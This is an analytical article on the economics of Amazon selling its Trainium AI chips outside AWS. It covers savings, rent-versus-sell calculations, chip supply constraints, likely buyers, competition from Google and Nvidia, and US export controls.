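Whether it is realistic depends on how many Nvidia chips each Trainium replaces. A million Trainium3 chips at $22,500 each would cost $22.5 billion. In SemiAnalysis's AgentX test, a Trainium3 did about as much work as one of Nvidia's GB300s. Even at the $53,000 estimated for the older GB200, a million Nvidia chips would cost $53 billion, so Amazon would save $30.5 billion. But a Trainium3 has only half the peak 8-bit speed of a GB200. By that measure, a million Trainium3s would replace half a million GB200s, which would cost $26.5 billion, and Amazon would save $4 billion.

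Amazon's total spending is still rising fast. D'Innocenzio puts its capital spending at $128 billion in 2025. The plan for 2026 is $220 billion, and Jassy expects to spend considerably more in 2027. A $30 billion saving would be large, but investors would see it only as a smaller increase in spending.

Jassy also expects Trainium to give Amazon an operating margin advantage of "several hundred basis points" over using other companies' chips for inference. Three hundred basis points is three percentage points, or $3 more profit on every $100 of sales. He did not say which sales he meant. Three points would be worth $5.5 billion a year on AWS's whole run rate of $184 billion. Millward reports that inference makes up well over half of AWS's AI revenue. On half of the $25 billion AI run rate, three points would be worth about $375 million a year.

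The larger reading fits better with the savings in capital spending. If Amazon spent $20 billion less on chips every year and each chip lasted five years, its annual costs would fall by $4 billion at first and by $20 billion after five years. Savings of that size would be visible in AWS's overall margin.

AWS's operating margin rose from about 34.5% in the third quarter of 2025 to 38.7% a year later. On the October call, Jassy said that owning the chip gives AWS "structural cost advantages", but Amazon hasn't said how much of the increase came from chips. AWS also sold far more services over the same period, which spreads its fixed costs over more sales.

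鲍 reports that, according to Amazon, customers using Graviton and Trainium also saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter. Amazon may have calculated this from its own price-performance claims. If its chips do 30% more work per dollar, customers who spend $25 billion a year on them would otherwise have spent $32.5 billion, a saving of just under $2 billion a quarter. In that case, the figure is not new evidence that the chips are cheaper.

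### What the accounts leave out

Amazon reports results for three segments (North America, International and AWS), and the chip business is not one of them. Amazon publishes the chip business's run rate as a highlight, but its accounts have no matching line. Bloomberg Law called the April figure a "rare glimpse" of the unit's scale.

Amazon does not disclose how much profit its chip business makes, which is the most important missing figure. Nor does it disclose what it spends on designing chips or what it pays TSMC. It also doesn't divide the run rate between Trainium, Graviton and Nitro, so outsiders can't tell how fast Trainium is growing.

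Outside sales would be Amazon's first Trainium revenue from customers who take possession of the hardware at an agreed price. Investors may still not see the figure, because Amazon could include it in AWS's total.

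## Why would Amazon sell chips that AWS can already rent out?

Amazon would sell Trainium systems mainly to reach customers who won't run their AI in AWS, and to get its money back sooner. Whether this makes Amazon more money overall depends on supply. If TSMC and the memory makers can't produce more for Amazon, every chip it sells is one that AWS can't rent out.

The plan looked odd from the start, because a company with too few chips would normally raise rental prices or ration them rather than look for a new kind of customer. In the June interview about outside sales, DeSantis also called Trainium3 "largely sold out". Amazon had predicted in February that customers would commit to nearly all of the Trainium3 supply by mid-2026. Jassy's explanation in October was stranger. He said demand for Trainium was so strong that customers kept asking for it outside AWS, 鲍 reports.

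Timing explains part of this, because outside sales start in late 2027 at the earliest and so mostly involve chips that TSMC hasn't made yet. Amazon can try to order more of those, but AWS's customers want them too. Jassy said in July that customers had already reserved most of AWS's 2027 capacity and quite a bit of 2028's, according to StatementDog's transcript, *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). He expected AWS to fall short of demand in 2026 and 2027.

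### What Amazon would gain

The best reason to sell is that many companies and governments don't want to rent. Selling chips to customers who would never have rented from AWS doesn't take away any of its rental business. Jassy said on the July call that 85% of the world's IT spending still goes on equipment outside the cloud. He expects that to reverse over 10 to 20 years, which is several generations of Trainium. DeSantis also mentioned growing demand outside the United States for computing under local control.

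Selling chips would also bring Amazon cash quickly, at a time when it is spending far more than its operations generate. If a Trainium3 chip costs $22,500 to make, the middle of SemiAnalysis's estimate, and sells for twice that, Amazon would be $22,500 ahead at once. If it instead rented out the chip and earned $7,500 after running costs in the first year, it would end that year $15,000 behind. For 100,000 chips, selling would leave Amazon with $3.75 billion more cash after the first year than renting, equal to about 9% of its $42.4 billion free cash outflow for the year to September.

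That would help, but Amazon doesn't depend on it. Jassy reportedly said in October that the company could pay for its plans, and Amazon has also borrowed money this year.

A buyer also provides the land, the building and the power. Jassy said Amazon starts spending on a data centre two years before it can install servers there. If each chip and its share of the other equipment need 1.2 kilowatts, 100,000 chips need 120 megawatts. At a construction cost of $12 million per megawatt, Amazon would avoid spending $1.44 billion. It would also avoid the risk that a power company connects the site late.

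Selling Trainium outside AWS would spread the design cost over more chips, but this would save Amazon relatively little. Suppose a generation costs $1 billion to design, including its software, and Amazon makes 1 million chips for itself. The design cost is then $1,000 per chip. If outside buyers take another 200,000, it falls to $833, a saving of less than 1% of what each chip costs to make. Those extra sales would matter much more to a start-up with one small customer, because AWS already buys enough chips to justify the design.

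Amazon can also undercut other chip sellers and still make money on each chip. Xie and colleagues think Bezos's old line, "your margin is my opportunity", applies to the prices those sellers charge.

### What AWS would lose

When AWS sells a chip, it gives up the chip and may also lose sales of the storage, security, networking and monitoring that the customer would have bought with it. Сизов (2026), in *Amazon сподівається кинути виклик Nvidia, продаючи свої чіпи штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's June article, calls this the biggest reason AWS had not sold its AI chips before.

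The loss could grow. According to Millward, Jassy said in October that customers who run AI go on to need more ordinary computing and storage for their agents. A company with its own Trainium racks might add these in its own building too, instead of renting them from AWS. It might even compete with AWS by renting the racks to other companies, unless the contract forbids it.

AWS could fill the empty space with Nvidia GPUs, but it would pay Nvidia's profit margin on each one. If Amazon sold a Trainium3 for $45,000, it would make a $22,500 profit. Replacing that chip with a GB200, at an estimated $53,000, would cost $30,500 more than making another Trainium3. Amazon would end up $8,000 worse off unless the Nvidia chip earned more rent.

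Repairs, spare parts and software support would also cost Amazon more per machine than they do inside AWS.

### One sale or five years of rent

AWS's list prices are a poor basis for comparing selling chips with renting them out, because customers take most of its AI capacity on contracts of at least five years, and such large customers negotiate their own prices. A better starting point is Jassy's statement in July that AWS's servers and network equipment take a little under three years on average to earn back their cost and last at least five or six years.

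The calculation below applies that average to one Trainium3 chip, with these assumptions:

- The hardware costs Amazon $22,500.
- Electricity, the building, repairs and everything else cost $4,730 a year, which is the 54 cents an hour implied by SemiAnalysis's estimates.
- Amazon earns back the hardware cost in three years. The rent must therefore be $12,230 a year, or about $1.40 an hour, leaving $7,500 after the other costs.
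- The customer pays for every hour, used or not, for five years.
- Amazon could earn 10% a year on its money elsewhere, so $1.10 a year from now is worth $1 today.

Renting out the chip for five years earns Amazon $37,500 after running costs. Because that money arrives over time, it is worth about $29,800 on the day the rental starts. Amazon would do equally well by selling the chip for that amount on the same day. The table shows how this price changes with the assumptions.

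| If Amazon keeps the chip | Sale price worth the same to Amazon | Markup over cost |
|---|---|---|
| It rents the chip out for five years | $29,800 | 33% |
| It rents the chip out for six years | $34,300 | 52% |
| It earns back the cost in two years instead of three | $44,700 | 99% |
| The chip earns no rent a tenth of the time | $25,000 | 11% |
| The customer leaves after three years and the next one pays half | $21,500 | None, 5% below cost |

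Customers who rent chips may also buy other AWS services, so Amazon needs a higher sale price to match what it earns from renting. If a customer spends another 25 cents on those services for each dollar of chip rent, and AWS keeps its usual 38.7% of that as profit, renting is worth $4,700 more per chip. If supporting an outside buyer also costs $3,000 per chip, Amazon would need to charge about $37,500, two-thirds more than the hardware costs to make.

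That seems achievable. At $45,000, Trainium3 would still process more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's GB300, based on SemiAnalysis's November results, and Amazon would make $7,500 more than by renting it out. Vera Rubin makes that price much harder to charge in late 2027, but it would also lower the rent AWS could charge for any Trainium3 it kept.

The weakest assumption is the three-year payback period. Jassy's figure is an average for all of AWS's servers, and Trainium may well earn back its cost faster because Amazon pays no Nvidia margin on it. With a two-year payback, renting is more profitable than even a $45,000 sale. Jassy's figure also may not include the cost of the building, in which case renting earns less than the table shows.

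Amazon also saves the full $4,730 a year only if it never builds the space. If the data centre is already built and the building accounts for $1,500 of that yearly figure, leaving the space empty costs Amazon about $6,000 over the five years in today's money. Selling therefore makes most sense for chips that AWS has no space for.

Jassy hasn't given a figure comparing the returns from selling chips and renting them out. Outsiders can't tell which return is higher without one, but Amazon doesn't seem to lose out by selling at a good price.

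### DeSantis's reply about underused AI

DeSantis dismissed the worry that sales would hurt AWS. "There's so much underconsumption in AI," he told Bloomberg, adding, "I'm not worried about it."

He presumably meant that companies use far less AI than they eventually will, so there will be enough business for both AWS and outside buyers. Jassy's July description of the market supports him. Jassy said a few AI labs and very popular applications use enormous amounts of computing, while at the other extreme companies use AI to cut costs, for example in customer service. The programs that companies already run their businesses on fall in between, and most don't yet use AI much. He expects that middle group to become the largest.

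This is a reasonable forecast of demand, but it answers the concern about harm to AWS only if Amazon can get more chips. Suppose AWS has customers for 3 million chips and Amazon can make only 2 million. If Amazon sells 100,000 of them, AWS has to turn away customers for 1.1 million chips instead of 1 million. Stronger demand makes the harm worse, because AWS could have charged more rent for the chips Amazon sold.

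DeSantis is right about the longer term, though. Selling some racks to companies that wanted their own is unlikely to leave AWS short of customers. The sales mainly hurt customers who are already waiting, and only for as long as the shortage lasts.

### What limits the number of chips

A Trainium chip needs advanced silicon, a specialised package and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Amazon buys all of them from companies that also supply its rivals. If it could get enough silicon for 3 million chips, packaging for 2.5 million and memory for 2 million, it could make only 2 million chips.

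TSMC makes the silicon in factories that take years to build and equip. Apple, Nvidia and AMD use its most advanced production lines too, so TSMC has to divide the output among customers who all want more. It can't quickly convert an older line, because the newest circuits need different machines.

**Packaging.** Trainium3 has four stacks of HBM, each connected to the chip by 1,024 data wires. An ordinary circuit board can't hold that many wires in so little space, so the manufacturer mounts the chip and memory side by side on a thin layer with much finer wiring, then attaches the assembly to a board. If each wire carries 9.6 billion bits a second, the 4,096 wires carry about 4.9 terabytes a second, which is Trainium3's memory speed. TSMC does much of the industry's packaging of this kind, and packaging capacity can run short even when there is enough silicon.

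SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each of Trainium3's HBM stacks holds 36 gigabytes, typically in 12 layers of memory chips joined by tiny vertical connections. One bad layer can spoil a stack, so even if 99% of layers were good, about 11% of stacks would be faulty. Trainium4 will have twice as much memory per chip, so the HBM in 1 million Trainium3 chips would be enough for only 500,000 Trainium4 chips.

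The memory shortage has already raised Amazon's costs. Jassy said in July that higher memory prices had increased the company's planned 2026 capital spending from about $200 billion to about $220 billion. The increase covers all kinds of memory, not only HBM. AWS can pass those price rises on in new contracts, but not in existing ones, whose prices are fixed for the whole term. If Amazon sold the chips to outside customers, it could charge them close to what it paid for the memory.

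### What Amazon has secured for 2027

Amazon has not disclosed how many Trainium chips TSMC will make for it in 2027, but two customers could take most of them. OpenAI will start to receive its 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity that year, and Anthropic will get up to 5 gigawatts, according to Amazon's first-quarter results. The combined 7 gigawatts would run about 5.8 million Trainium3 chips at 1.2 kilowatts each.

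Amazon installed perhaps 1.2 million Trainium chips in the year to spring 2026. If annual installations doubled in each of the next two years, it would install another 7.2 million by spring 2028, and the two labs' full commitments would take about 80% of them. The labs won't need all of those chips by then, because their agreements run for eight and ten years. Trainium4 will probably use more power per chip, so each gigawatt will need fewer chips. Even so, Uber, Pinterest, Bedrock and every outside buyer would be competing for the rest.

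DeSantis told Bloomberg that getting enough supply from TSMC would be the main challenge, TechSpot reports. Amazon can hire salespeople and repair technicians within a year, but a new TSMC production line would take longer, however much Amazon is willing to pay.

Bshara, Annapurna's co-founder, was more upbeat about the same shortage in a Taiwanese television interview, 三立新聞網's *獨家／「沒魏哲家活不下去」三立財經台專訪AWS副總 揭台積電合作內幕* (2026). He said demand was soaring and urged Taiwanese suppliers to expand faster. TSMC was an early investor in Annapurna and works with it on advanced manufacturing, packaging and production in Arizona. Asked about tight capacity, Bshara said TSMC was still the default choice. That long relationship may help Amazon secure more of TSMC's limited output, but it also means Amazon has no obvious second supplier for its best chips.

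Outside sales could increase the supply of chips. Chen (2026), in *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call*, connects AWS's decision to sell its chips with TSMC's capacity. One possible link is order size. A manufacturer is more willing to build a new line if a customer promises to fill it for years, and Amazon can promise larger orders if it has outside buyers as well as AWS. Deposits from those buyers could help pay for the commitment.

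If an extra order for 200,000 chips led TSMC and the memory makers to produce 200,000 more, AWS would lose nothing. If they produced only 50,000 more, the other 150,000 would come out of AWS's share. Amazon probably can't know how many more they would produce until it negotiates, and larger orders won't help much while every other chip company is placing them too.

### Is Amazon short of customers, or of buildings?

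Awesome Capital's *Amazon In Talks To Sell Its Trainium AI Chips To Other Firms* (2026), a repost from the financial blog ZeroHedge, suggests, much less flatteringly, that Amazon may lack either the demand or the capacity to use all its chips itself. A lack of capacity is more plausible.

The blog's evidence for weak demand is that the prices of tokens and rented computing were falling. Token prices can fall because tokens become cheaper to produce, as they did when better software halved the cost per token on Nvidia's B200 this autumn. Spending can also rise while prices fall, if customers buy enough extra tokens. The number of tokens processed on Bedrock grew nearly 17-fold in the year to the third quarter, so customers would have spent about 70% more even if the price per token had dropped by 90%. A fall in the rent for a given chip is better evidence, although the arrival of a faster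 chip can also lower the rent for older ones.

AWS's own figures show a shortage of capacity rather than a glut. Its sales growth rose from 36.7% in the second quarter to 39.3% in the third. *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reports that customers had booked AWS's capacity for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027. The sales growth is stronger evidence than the bookings, which are Amazon's own claim and many of which come from AI labs that Amazon partly owns.

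The timing of the plan is also evidence against a surplus. A company with unwanted chips in June 2026 would try to sell them that summer, not at the end of 2027. Amazon buys most servers only a few months before it installs them, and Jassy said the company wouldn't spend the money if the demand wasn't there.

A shortage of buildings is harder to rule out. Power was AWS's biggest constraint in 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of that year's results calls. Jassy wrote in Amazon's April letter that AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025 and expects to double its total by the end of 2027. That is growth of about 41% a year. If Trainium production doubles every year, the chips will need space faster than AWS is adding it, unless AWS retires old machines or buys fewer Nvidia chips.

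AWS doesn't plan to buy fewer Nvidia GPUs, and Amazon says it will add 2 million GPUs. If each needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment, they will use 4 gigawatts, slightly more than the power capacity AWS added in 2025. If that leaves AWS without enough power for all its Trainium chips, an outside buyer with an empty, powered building could use the ones AWS would otherwise have to store.

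DeSantis's remark about TSMC suggests that chip supply limited AWS more than building space did in November 2026. That could change by late 2027, particularly if TSMC expands and a few of AWS's sites open late. If it does, Amazon could sell the chips that AWS has no room to install.

Selling chips outside AWS would also protect Amazon if demand did weaken. Amazon has to order chips from TSMC many months before delivery, without knowing whether OpenAI and Anthropic will be able to pay for all the capacity they have reserved. With outside customers, it could sell some of those chips instead of leaving them idle. But a downturn that hurt both labs would probably also mean fewer buyers and lower prices, so Amazon would recover less from these sales when it most needed the money.

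## Who might buy, and how do Nvidia and Google compete for them?

The most likely buyers of Trainium systems are AI labs, smaller cloud companies, large firms, and governments or companies that want their computing under local control. Google already sells its TPUs to some of these customers, and Nvidia competes for all of them.

Amazon hadn't named a buyer by the end of November, according to Voltgrid News' *Amazon Reportedly Tests Trainium Outside AWS, Sales From Late 2027* (2026). Any list of buyers is therefore guesswork, based mostly on who rents Trainium now and who buys from Google.

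| Possible buyers | Known link to Trainium | Google's TPU sales to similar customers |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to rent it | Anthropic is a main customer |
| Other cloud companies | None named | Oracle and Crux AI will offer TPUs |
| Large firms | Uber and Pinterest have agreed to rent it | Financial companies and others, unnamed |
| Governments and local operators | AWS plans to install it in Riyadh with Humain, a Saudi AI company | No buyer named |

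### AI laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI would need the least help from Amazon. They already plan to run their models on Trainium, and they employ engineers who can write fast code for it.

They might not save money by buying, though. Amazon would need to charge roughly $37,500 for a Trainium3 to do as well as it would by renting the chip out. At that price, a buyer would spend $12,230 a year over five years, including $4,730 a year for electricity, housing and repairs. That equals the estimated rent, and the buyer would have to pay most of the money at the start. Buying makes more sense for a lab that has an empty building with power and can't get enough capacity from AWS.

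Anthropic has already bought hardware from Google, one of its investors. ServerNews reports that a good share of the TPUs Google planned to ship to outside data centres would go to Anthropic. Anthropic could make a similar deal with Amazon, but there are no reports that the two are discussing one.

Smaller labs may have designed their models for other hardware. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, who founded the research firm, argues that the biggest gains come from designing models and chips together. His example is DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose models run poorly on Google's TPUs because it designed their experts to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips. A lab with a model like that might have to redesign it before Trainium became a practical choice.

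### Smaller cloud companies

Dozens of smaller companies, often called neoclouds, rent out accelerators, mostly Nvidia's. Curry expects some demand from data centre operators like these. Trainium would give them a second supplier and possibly a cheaper product to offer.

A neocloud's main problem would be keeping its Trainium chips busy. Suppose it pays $1.56 an hour to own a Trainium3 and rents it out for $2.50, while a GB300 costs $2.31 an hour to own and rents for $4. If customers use the GB300s 90% of the time and the Trainium3s 60% of the time, the company makes $1.29 an hour on each GB300 and loses 6 cents an hour on each Trainium3. The rents are made up, but lower use is a serious risk because far more customers have software ready for Nvidia's chips.

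A neocloud renting out Trainium chips would also compete with AWS, which rents out the same chips and pays less for them. AWS could cut its rental prices at any time, and the neocloud would still have to pay for its racks.

Nvidia's investments are another obstacle for Amazon. Patel says Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is "bankrolling neoclouds" to create a "multipolar world". Patel seems to mean a market with many cloud companies instead of a few giants that can make their own chips. A neocloud that relies on Nvidia for investment and early deliveries may not want to fill a data center with a rival's chips, even if Nvidia never objects.

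Google's solution has been to find new partners such as Crux AI, which is backed by the investment firm Blackstone and will offer TPUs to its own customers. Amazon may need a similar partner, because an existing neocloud has more to lose by trying Trainium.

### Large firms

A large firm has good reason to own accelerators if it uses them day and night or can't move its data to a public cloud. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said in October that TPU demand was coming from AI labs, capital markets, financial institutions and other enterprises (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*).

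Kurian also said that Google's TPU customers start in its cloud. If Amazon's customers do the same, its first corporate buyers will probably be companies that already rent Trainium, such as Uber or Pinterest. They will have moved some software to the chip and will know how well it runs. Neither Uber nor Pinterest has said it wants to own the hardware.

At $45,000 a chip, a 144-chip UltraServer would cost about $6.5 million, plus any work on the building. Many large firms could afford that, but they would find it harder to justify hiring Trainium specialists for a single machine, particularly if they already own Nvidia systems. Amazon would find it easier to support a few buyers who each placed a $100 million order, enough for about 15 UltraServers.

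### Governments and local control

*剑指英伟达！报道：亚马逊洽谈向其他公司出售自研AI芯片* links the demand for local control that DeSantis described to "sovereign cloud" services, which operate under local law and usually store and process data within the country. Demand for these services has grown in Europe, where some people want to rely less on American technology or stop using it.

Owning Trainium racks would meet part of this demand. When AWS runs a data centre in Germany, an American company still operates the machines, and a US court may be able to order it to hand over data. A German company that owned and ran the racks itself would reduce that risk, but would still depend on Amazon for updates. Some foreign buyers may also need an American export licence. Customers who want no American technology will rule out Trainium, but also Nvidia's chips and Google's TPUs.

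Buyers would also need a model to run. Anthropic doesn't let customers download Claude, so a ministry couldn't simply install it on its own racks. Xie and colleagues note that Amazon released the weights of Ergo, so the ministry could use that model instead. TechSpot reports that Amazon became interested in open-weight models by thinking about what customers will want in several years, and that such models give customers more control over their data.

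Trainium's best-known link to this kind of customer is the plan with Humain. According to ServerNews, AWS and Humain will jointly build a campus in Riyadh with up to 150,000 Nvidia GB300 and Trainium chips. Humain would be an obvious company for Amazon to approach, but a joint project with AWS is not an outside sale, and ServerNews doesn't mention talks about buying chips.

Governments can also get tight control without buying Trainium. Amazon says AWS and Nvidia plan to build AI factories with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs for the US government, for uses including classified work. AWS will provide the secure infrastructure. If an agency that does classified work accepts machines that AWS runs, some foreign governments may accept a similar arrangement with a local operator.

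### Google's head start

Google's sale of TPUs is the closest precedent, since Google also designed its chips for its own data centres and rented them out for years before selling any.

It is unclear exactly when Google's TPU sales began. 金融界's *谷歌AI基础设施首席技术官否认对外出售TPU是落后原因，称将签更多这类分销合作* (2026) dates the first direct deliveries to 2025, but a note on the article says that AI wrote it from third-party data. In April 2026 Pichai said Google was about to begin delivering to customers' data centres, and in July *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) still described the hardware business as just beginning. 2026 is therefore the safer date for sales of any significant size.

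Google sells complete systems, as Amazon intends to. Kurian said a TPU system includes the hardware, system software, compilers and optical networking. Customers can install one in their own data centre or rent TPUs from Google or, under the new agreements, from Oracle or Crux AI. In November Google added two configurations, one to protect sensitive data while the chips process it and one for very large workloads (EconoTimes, *Google Adds Two TPU Systems for Sensitive Data and Large AI Workloads*, 2026). The first should appeal to banks and governments that Amazon might also want as customers.

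Google's TPU system sales have grown quickly, and by the third quarter of 2026 they were "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth. Kurian counted more than 100 significant TPU customers, while EconoTimes gives the number as nearly 100. Kurian's count covers everyone who uses TPUs, so most of these customers may only rent them. Google Cloud has also become more profitable while selling hardware, with its operating margin rising from about 24% to 36% in a year.

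Google has not published its direct TPU revenue or the value of individual contracts. *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다* (정, 2026) reports that Kurian said the number of deals worth over $100 million had doubled. It also gives Morgan Stanley's forecast that direct TPU sales will reach $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028.

Morgan Stanley's $84 billion forecast for 2027 is more than two-thirds of Google Cloud's entire annual revenue at its third-quarter pace ($30.7 billion a quarter, or about $123 billion a year). If Amazon sold $5 billion of Trainium systems a year, Google's forecast sales would be about 17 times as large. Even if the forecast were four times too high, Google's sales would still be about four times Amazon's.

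Kurian has also said that Google's TPU business is more than twice the size of the next largest cloud company's accelerator business. He presumably meant Amazon's, but he didn't say how he measured size. If Trainium brings in $15 billion to $20 billion a year, Google's TPUs would need to bring in only about $30 billion to $40 billion for the claim to be true, and most of that could come from renting them out.

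Renting out TPUs is apparently very profitable too. Kurian says in *Google Cloud CEO* (Haranas, 2026) that Google earns back its spending on AI servers in less than two years overall, and that this takes half as long with its own chips as with GPUs. If so, Google, like Amazon, has little reason to sell a chip cheaply to a customer who would have rented it.

Google's critics argue that it hurt its own AI research and fell behind its rivals by selling chips its researchers could have used. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, denied this on December 1, 金融界 reports. He said that keeping the research at the frontier was still the main goal and that Google would sign more distribution deals.

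Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Google's researchers can't use a TPU that sits in a customer's building, but Google might not have had the power to run it anyway. Vahdat said Google would be much better off if it had to predict demand only 12 to 18 months ahead, instead of two to four years, and that it was trying to get power faster. Amazon will face a similar complaint, mainly from AWS customers who are waiting for Trainium.

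Shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell nearly 12% on October 29, the day after the company reported those strong cloud results. Haranas doesn't give a reason for the fall, so it is poor evidence against TPU sales.

Google's experience suggests that Amazon could sell a lot quickly once it has a product and a large first customer. But Google has made TPUs for 12 years, and by late 2027 it will have sold them to outside data centres for at least a year, so it will know far more than Amazon about what goes wrong after delivery.

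### Nvidia's size and its hold on the market

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter it announced in November 2026, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Curry gives $81.6 billion for a quarter earlier in the year. The $34.2 billion increase is more than Amazon's chip business earns in a year at its $25 billion run rate. Jassy estimates that a stand-alone Amazon chip company would earn $50 billion a year. Nvidia takes in that much in about 39 days at the pace it reported in November.

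Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, joins 72 GPUs. Buck (2026) announced in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* that AWS began renting it out on December 1. According to Haranas, Garman says it is two and a half times as fast as the GB300 system for inference and nearly twice as fast for training. Nvidia may have a newer system by the time Amazon delivers its first systems outside its own cloud. StorageReview's *AWS and NVIDIA to Deploy 2 Million More GPUs in 2027-2028* lists Rubin Ultra among the chips AWS will receive in 2027 and 2028.

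Nvidia's size gives it great influence over suppliers. If its gross margin is its usual 75% or so, it spends roughly $29 billion a quarter on making its products. Amazon's Trainium chips for the whole year to spring 2026 would have cost about $27 billion, even at the estimated price of the newer Trainium3. Nvidia is therefore a much bigger customer for TSMC and the memory makers, though they also have good reason to serve Amazon well. Voltgrid News identifies TSMC's 3-nanometre production as the limit on Trainium, and Nvidia's Rubin GPUs also need 3-nanometre chips.

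The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Huang in April whether this hold on scarce supplies was Nvidia's biggest advantage. Huang emphasized software, arguing that the largest gains come from rewriting algorithms for each generation of chips, and that researchers need a programmable chip with CUDA to do it. He also compared Nvidia's GPUs to Formula 1 cars, which anyone can drive at 100 miles an hour but only experts can push to the limit. Nvidia sends engineers to its biggest customers, and they sometimes double the speed of the customers' software.

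If Nvidia's customers also need experts to get full speed from their chips, the problem isn't unique to Trainium. That helps Amazon a little, though Nvidia has many more experts to send to customers.

Nvidia could also cut prices by a third and still have a gross margin of about 62%. If hardware makes up the same share of the cost for a GB300 as for a GB200, that cut would lower the GB300's cost from $2.31 to about $1.81 an hour. A Trainium3 sold for $45,000 would then produce at most about 1.2 times as many tokens per dollar as the GB300.

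But Nvidia would give up about $36 billion a quarter if it offered that discount to every data centre customer, and it won't do that to stop Amazon from selling a few billion dollars of chips a year. It is more likely to invest in particular customers or help them with their software. A general price cut would be plausible only if supply caught up with demand.

### What Huang has said about Trainium

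In the April interview, Huang dismissed Trainium's growth as "100% Anthropic". He said the same about TPUs, and called Anthropic a unique case rather than a trend.

Huang exaggerated, because OpenAI has also made a large commitment to Trainium. But Amazon partly owns both OpenAI and Anthropic, so adding OpenAI's demand to Anthropic's does little to show that an ordinary company would buy the chip. Google's 100 TPU customers are some evidence against Huang's claim, though Google hasn't said how much of its revenue comes from Anthropic.

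Telecomlive's *Jensen Huang on Google, Meta, Anthropic and other companies making AI chips* reports that Huang thinks people are wrong to see his customers' chip projects as a threat to Nvidia. He has an obvious interest in that view, but it is partly right, because Amazon has been increasing its orders from Nvidia while it develops Trainium. A sale of Trainium outside Amazon's cloud would test his argument better, particularly if Amazon had not invested in the buyer.

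### AMD and AI companies' own chips

AMD already sells accelerators to other companies, so a buyer who mainly wants an alternative to Nvidia doesn't have to wait for Amazon until late 2027. AMD also doesn't run a cloud that competes with its customers. Trainium3 performed better per dollar than AMD's MI355X in SemiAnalysis's test, but to compete on that basis, Amazon would have to keep much of the advantage after adding its profit.

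Several of the largest possible buyers are making their own chips. Meta has MTIA, Microsoft has Maia, and OpenAI is working on a chip with the chip designer Broadcom. These companies have the engineers to use Trainium well, but those engineers can also help design a replacement. They might still buy Trainium until their own chips are ready, which would give Amazon useful revenue but not a secure long-term business.

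### Amazon as an Nvidia customer

In December, Garman said AWS would deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over two years, repeating a plan Amazon had announced earlier in 2026 for 2027 to 2028. That plan followed a March deal for about 1 million GPUs, which Nvidia will deliver from 2026 until the end of 2027, according to Techzine. Amazon describes the 2 million as additional, so the two plans should bring AWS about 3 million GPUs by the end of 2028.

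SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 costs $53,000. At that price, Amazon would spend $106 billion on the 2 million Nvidia GPUs, or about $53 billion a year, many times what it could expect from its first outside sales of Trainium. Newer chips will probably cost more, though Amazon may get a discount.

Amazon says it increased the order because demand for Nvidia's chips exceeded its expectations. This shows that many AWS customers still want Nvidia, even when they can rent Trainium in the same cloud. A customer with years of CUDA code may choose Nvidia at almost any price, so this demand doesn't show that Trainium is a poor chip. But outside buyers will often have CUDA code too.

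Amazon and Nvidia need each other. If Amazon spent $53 billion a year with Nvidia, that would be about 11% of Nvidia's revenue at its current pace, so Nvidia would be foolish to punish Amazon for selling chips. Amazon can't easily do without Nvidia's GPUs while its customers keep asking for them. Trainium probably helps Amazon negotiate with Nvidia, because Amazon can credibly threaten to install more of its own chips.

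### Nvidia's connections in Trainium4

Amazon may also use Nvidia's technology inside its own machines. According to Nvidia, AWS is designing Trainium4 to work with Nvidia's NVLink connections and its standard rack design, MGX.

The two companies extended the plan in 2026. Annapurna will now work with Nvidia's custom high-bandwidth memory, NVHBM, which Amazon says would be faster and use less power. Amazon also says the combination would let it put Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs in a common rack design.

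The plan still seems to be active, but Amazon hasn't said when customers will get a Trainium4 system with NVLink. Garman didn't mention NVLink in the December remarks about Trainium4 that Haranas quotes, and AWS's published figures for the chip's connections are for its own network. The first Trainium4 UltraServers may therefore use Amazon's links, with an NVLink version later.

A shared rack design could make Trainium easier to sell. A company that had already prepared its building for Nvidia's racks could add Trainium without new power and cooling, and move GPUs and Trainium chips between projects more easily. But Amazon would have to buy some parts of each system from Nvidia, its largest competitor. That would reduce Amazon's cost advantage, make it depend on Nvidia for deliveries, and give Nvidia revenue from each sale.

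## Which export rules would apply to Trainium systems sold abroad?

Amazon would need an American export licence to sell a Trainium3 system to a company in Singapore, Saudi Arabia or China, but normally not to one in Germany or Japan. The US government would refuse most sales to Chinese companies, even for data centres in other countries.

The newest rules are in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of technology with military uses. The rules took effect on November 19, but the Bureau is still taking comments and may revise them before Amazon's first sale outside its own cloud.

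### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits used to represent each value. The multiplication keeps a chip that does fewer but more precise calculations from looking weaker than it is.

A chip's TPP is the highest result across the number formats it supports. AWS's published speeds for Trainium3 give results of 20,136 with 8-bit numbers (2,517 × 8), 10,736 with 16-bit numbers (671 × 16) and 10,068 with 4-bit numbers (2,517 × 4), so its TPP is about 20,100. This calculation is not an official classification.

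Since October 2023, the strictest category, 3A090.a, has included any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to a Mondaq summary. Trainium3's TPP is more than four times that threshold. Servers and racks containing such chips fall under a separate category, 4A090, so selling complete systems would not avoid the controls.

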